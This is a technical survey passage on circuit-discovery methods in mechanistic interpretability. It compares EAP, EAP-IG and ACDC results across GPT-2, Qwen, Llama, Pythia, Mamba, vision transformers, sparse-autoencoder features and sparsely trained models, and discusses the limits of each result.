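Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark compares discovery methods on four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which are split into easy and hard sets. They included the last two because researchers had hardly studied them, and progress on familiar tasks alone might not generalise. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

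The benchmark includes only the eleven model-task pairs in which the model does the task reasonably well. GPT-2 Small qualifies only for IOI, because it answers 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 3% of the science questions correctly. Much of the field's experience comes from GPT-2 Small, which cannot do most of the benchmark's tasks.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. The table combines some of their results with the original ones. It reports CMD, the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. One version of EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings, and the other interpolates the activations inside the model. "Filtered edges" discards edges with unstable scores,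 and "Whole paths" scores complete routes from input to output instead of single edges.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
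| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Filtered edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, all six methods are nearly perfect, so a user would have little reason to prefer one. On the same task in Qwen, exact patching and the path method do only moderately better than random scores. Qwen answers 99% of the IOI prompts correctly, so the drop isn't due to the model being bad at the task.

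Exact patching used fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor result. Mueller and colleagues also point out that it scores each edge separately, and these scores may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Separate scoring cannot be the whole explanation, since EAP-IG also scores edges separately and does very well on Qwen.

The ranking also changes between tasks in a single model. In Llama, the activation version of EAP-IG ties for first on IOI, but its CMD on the hard science questions is twice that of plain EAP. The filtered-edges entry has some of the best scores in the competition but does far worse than EAP on the multiple-choice questions in Llama.

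The input version of EAP-IG transfers best. Its CMD is 0.14 or lower in ten of the eleven combinations, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random scores. This is good evidence that the method can find faithful circuits well beyond GPT-2, at least when faithfulness is averaged over many circuit sizes. But it does not show that the circuits are repeatable. EAP-IG's IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B changed considerably when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts.

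The methods rank differently on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model. Attribution patching with integrated gradients on whole nodes has the highest CPR of any method on multiple choice in Llama (1.87), but ties for the lowest on the easy science questions in the same model (0.26). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

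The two metrics also appear to score different circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the input version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A set of circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.85 must have an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85. The method presumably selected edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Good results on both metrics therefore don't mean that one circuit has both properties.

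Two of the three teams in the competition reported no results on Gemma and few or none on Llama, so their methods have hardly been tested on the larger models. Arad and colleagues note that limited hardware access may explain some of the missing results. They did not compare running times.

### The same algorithm in larger models

Different models may use the same algorithm even if no discovery method works equally well on all of them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and gendered pronouns in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It used EAP-IG to find circuits at many points during training on 300 billion tokens, and required each circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's performance.

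Individual heads often changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 acted as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens but abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped continuing sequences, such as following "11" with "12", just as a head in the last layer began to. The model's performance stayed stable throughout, but a circuit defined by particular heads would have gone out of date.

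To test whether the IOI algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured three of its steps: the output of the name movers and copy-suppression heads, the signals that the S-inhibition heads send them, and the signals that the S-inhibition heads receive from heads that detect repetition. For each step they calculated

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all the components that could affect that step

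The S-inhibition heads' share is the drop in logit difference from ablating their signals to the name movers, divided by the drop from ablating the signals of all earlier heads. For example, if the drops are 1.5 and 2.0, the share is 75%. The shares stayed fairly steady during training and were generally above 50%. The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70%. The larger models gave similar results.

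This is good evidence that the main steps recur, but the circuits differed in their components and size. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate token heads, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 Small they lower the logit of the right name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and number of nodes, depending on the task. A circuit size that suits a small model may therefore be too small for a large one.

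Tigges and colleagues could recognise the algorithm because earlier researchers had already described it in GPT-2. They checked each head for known roles and used path patching to test the expected connections. EAP-IG alone would have returned lists of edges that differed between models, without showing that the edges served the same function. The finding also covers only simple tasks and one family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required, and they expect that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

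An earlier case study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), examined a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other manual techniques worked at that size and identified a small set of important heads and MLPs. Explaining these components was harder, as the researchers' account of what some heads computed was only partly correct when random letters replaced the usual answer letters.

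### IOI without attention heads

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network. It has no attention with which to look back at earlier tokens, and instead carries a hidden state forward:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the current input, so what the model keeps, adds and reads out can vary from token to token. Before this step, a convolution in each layer mixes in the last few tokens. Like a transformer, Mamba adds each layer's output to a residual stream, so edges between layers can still be defined.

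Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used these edges to study a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers. With whole layers as nodes, the graph has only 1,225 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts with three names because two-name prompts were so easy that the results were misleading. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model should name Lucas as the recipient. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

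They scored the edges with a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients and kept the smallest set that gave 85% accuracy. They then ran ACDC on that graph with each layer divided into its convolution, state-space and skip connections. The final circuit answered 88% of held-out prompts correctly. It slightly outperformed the circuit it came from, because the low threshold mostly removed edges that hurt performance.

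Several experiments pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. In one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked the task-specific information that layers pass between tokens, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, while only 18% included layer 0. The convolution in layer 39 moves information about each name one token forward. Subtracting one name's average representation in that layer and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95% of the time.

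These results show that EAP and ACDC can work on Mamba after researchers redefine the graph, but not that Mamba uses GPT-2's algorithm. Layer 39 represents a name's first and second mentions differently, so earlier layers must already have compared them, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how. Their prompts also came from four very similar templates. *Towards Universality* (2024) adds evidence from a simpler task, in which path patching located an induction circuit in Mamba that depends mainly on the hidden state in layer 17.

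Other work on Mamba gives less reason to expect compact, unique circuits. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), the best type of circuit had a necessity score of 0.72 but a sufficiency score of only 0.58. The paper attributes this gap to computation spread over several cooperating circuits, but a search that missed some of the relevant parts would produce the same gap.

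Jiang and Zhang (2026) found in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that the choice of unit also matters. They studied how Mamba's input gate, which controls how strongly a token changes the hidden state, reacts to boundary tokens such as the marker at the start of a text. In the original Mamba, each channel (a single dimension of the layer's internal signal) has its own gate, and the channels that reacted most selectively to the start marker also mattered most when ablated. This correspondence did not hold in Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads that share a gate.

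In the largest Mamba-2 model that Jiang and Zhang tested, ablating the 254 heads that responded selectively to the start marker did great damage. Ablating another set, chosen only for strong activation, did at least as much. The two sets shared only 13 heads, about as many as two random sets would share, since each contains about 5% of the heads. The result shows that moving to Mamba-2 can change whether a set of units is unique, even within one family of architectures. It does not directly test ACDC or EAP, because Jiang and Zhang located heads from their activations instead of searching for edges.

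### Circuits in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, so the graph needs little change. Corrupted inputs need a different method, because a photograph has no single word to replace. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) made them by cutting out the object and using an image model to fill the gap with plausible background. A circuit for recognising zebras should then depend on the zebra, because the background is the same in both images.

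The Vi-CD method adapts ACDC. It removes an edge if doing so has little effect on the logit difference for the target class. To save time, it gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node, which reduces the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads. The tests covered ViT-B, an image classifier, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. For each class, the search used 128 images that the model classified correctly.

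On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their target class almost perfectly with less than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and using more interpolation steps hardly helped. EAP performed about as well as random pruning at every circuit size. On OpenCLIP, both gradient methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the graph.

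This reverses the pattern on Qwen, where gradient methods outperformed exact patching. The comparison may favour Vi-CD, since Żukowska and colleagues adapted the gradient methods to vision themselves. Each accuracy test also used only images of the target class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" too readily would score well even if it mislabelled horses as zebras.

An experiment with misleading text gives stronger evidence that the edges matter. Writing the name of another object on an image can make OpenCLIP misclassify the image. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that respond to such text and suppressed the corresponding signals. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

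Vi-CD still found different circuits for the same class when given different images, with Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8 between them. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the model, though edges near the cutoff for inclusion could also contribute. Anani and colleagues' subsampling method might help, because it can be combined with different discovery methods. On image classifiers, it improved the circuits' accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image by up to 56%, but those circuits consisted of neurons, not edges.

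### Features as nodes

Circuits could be easier to read if their nodes were sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads and MLPs, since a feature may correspond to a recognisable concept. David Udell tested this in a project for SPAR, an AI safety mentoring programme, by replicating an existing feature-level discovery method on GPT-2 Small. The method scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. It scores edges between features similarly, but subtracts effects that pass through intermediate features.

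Udell argued that if a circuit explains an output, its last and most important feature should at least fit the predicted word. The table shows the results on five prompts.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
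| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

By Udell's count, the top feature fitted the prediction on two of the five prompts, the first and the fourth. Even on those two, the features that fed into it did not help, since most had no clear meaning and one promoted casual exclamations in both cases. This failure occurred in the model on which most circuit methods were developed, so a new unit of analysis can cause problems even without a new architecture. But five prompts are a small sample, and the surnames arguably explain part of the prediction "Jordan".

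Udell attributes the problem to autoencoders that describe each part of the model separately, and points to Anthropic's more successful work with cross-layer transcoders. These networks imitate a model's MLPs using features that can affect several later layers. Anthropic used them to describe how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, so its scope is narrower than a task circuit's. A graph for "36 + 59" can be correct even if the model handles "36 + 60" differently. Using one graph per prompt avoids merging the mechanisms of different prompts, but a claim about addition in general requires graphs or interventions on many other sums.

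### Models trained to have sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are non-zero, instead of looking for better units in an existing model. They then pruned the models on narrow tasks and obtained smaller, more readable circuits than in ordinary models with the same task loss. Wu and colleagues tested sparse training and found little sign that it makes one circuit work for every template.

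An independent replication on three tasks mostly confirmed the difference in size. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and for a simplified version of IOI. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, and the reduction was modest.

The replication then tested whether the circuits reflected what the models actually do, and found several problems:

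- Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 nodes gave more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the real pronoun task.
- In one pronoun circuit, a head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were almost silent on all other tokens.
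- Some nodes changed their meaning. One detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

The clearest test came from the simplified IOI task, in which a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should lead to "him", for Leo. The two people in the training prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could answer correctly by using Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on them. Runs that differed only in their random starting points could therefore find circuits with opposite behaviour on new prompts.

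Some of these failures may come from the ablation method. Gao and colleagues replaced pruned activations with averages, whereas the replication used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Pruning also shrinks the residual stream, and the model's final normalisation scales it back up, so a few nodes can have more influence than in the full model. Fixing the scale at its original value made circuits much larger. On the simplified IOI task, this change improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.
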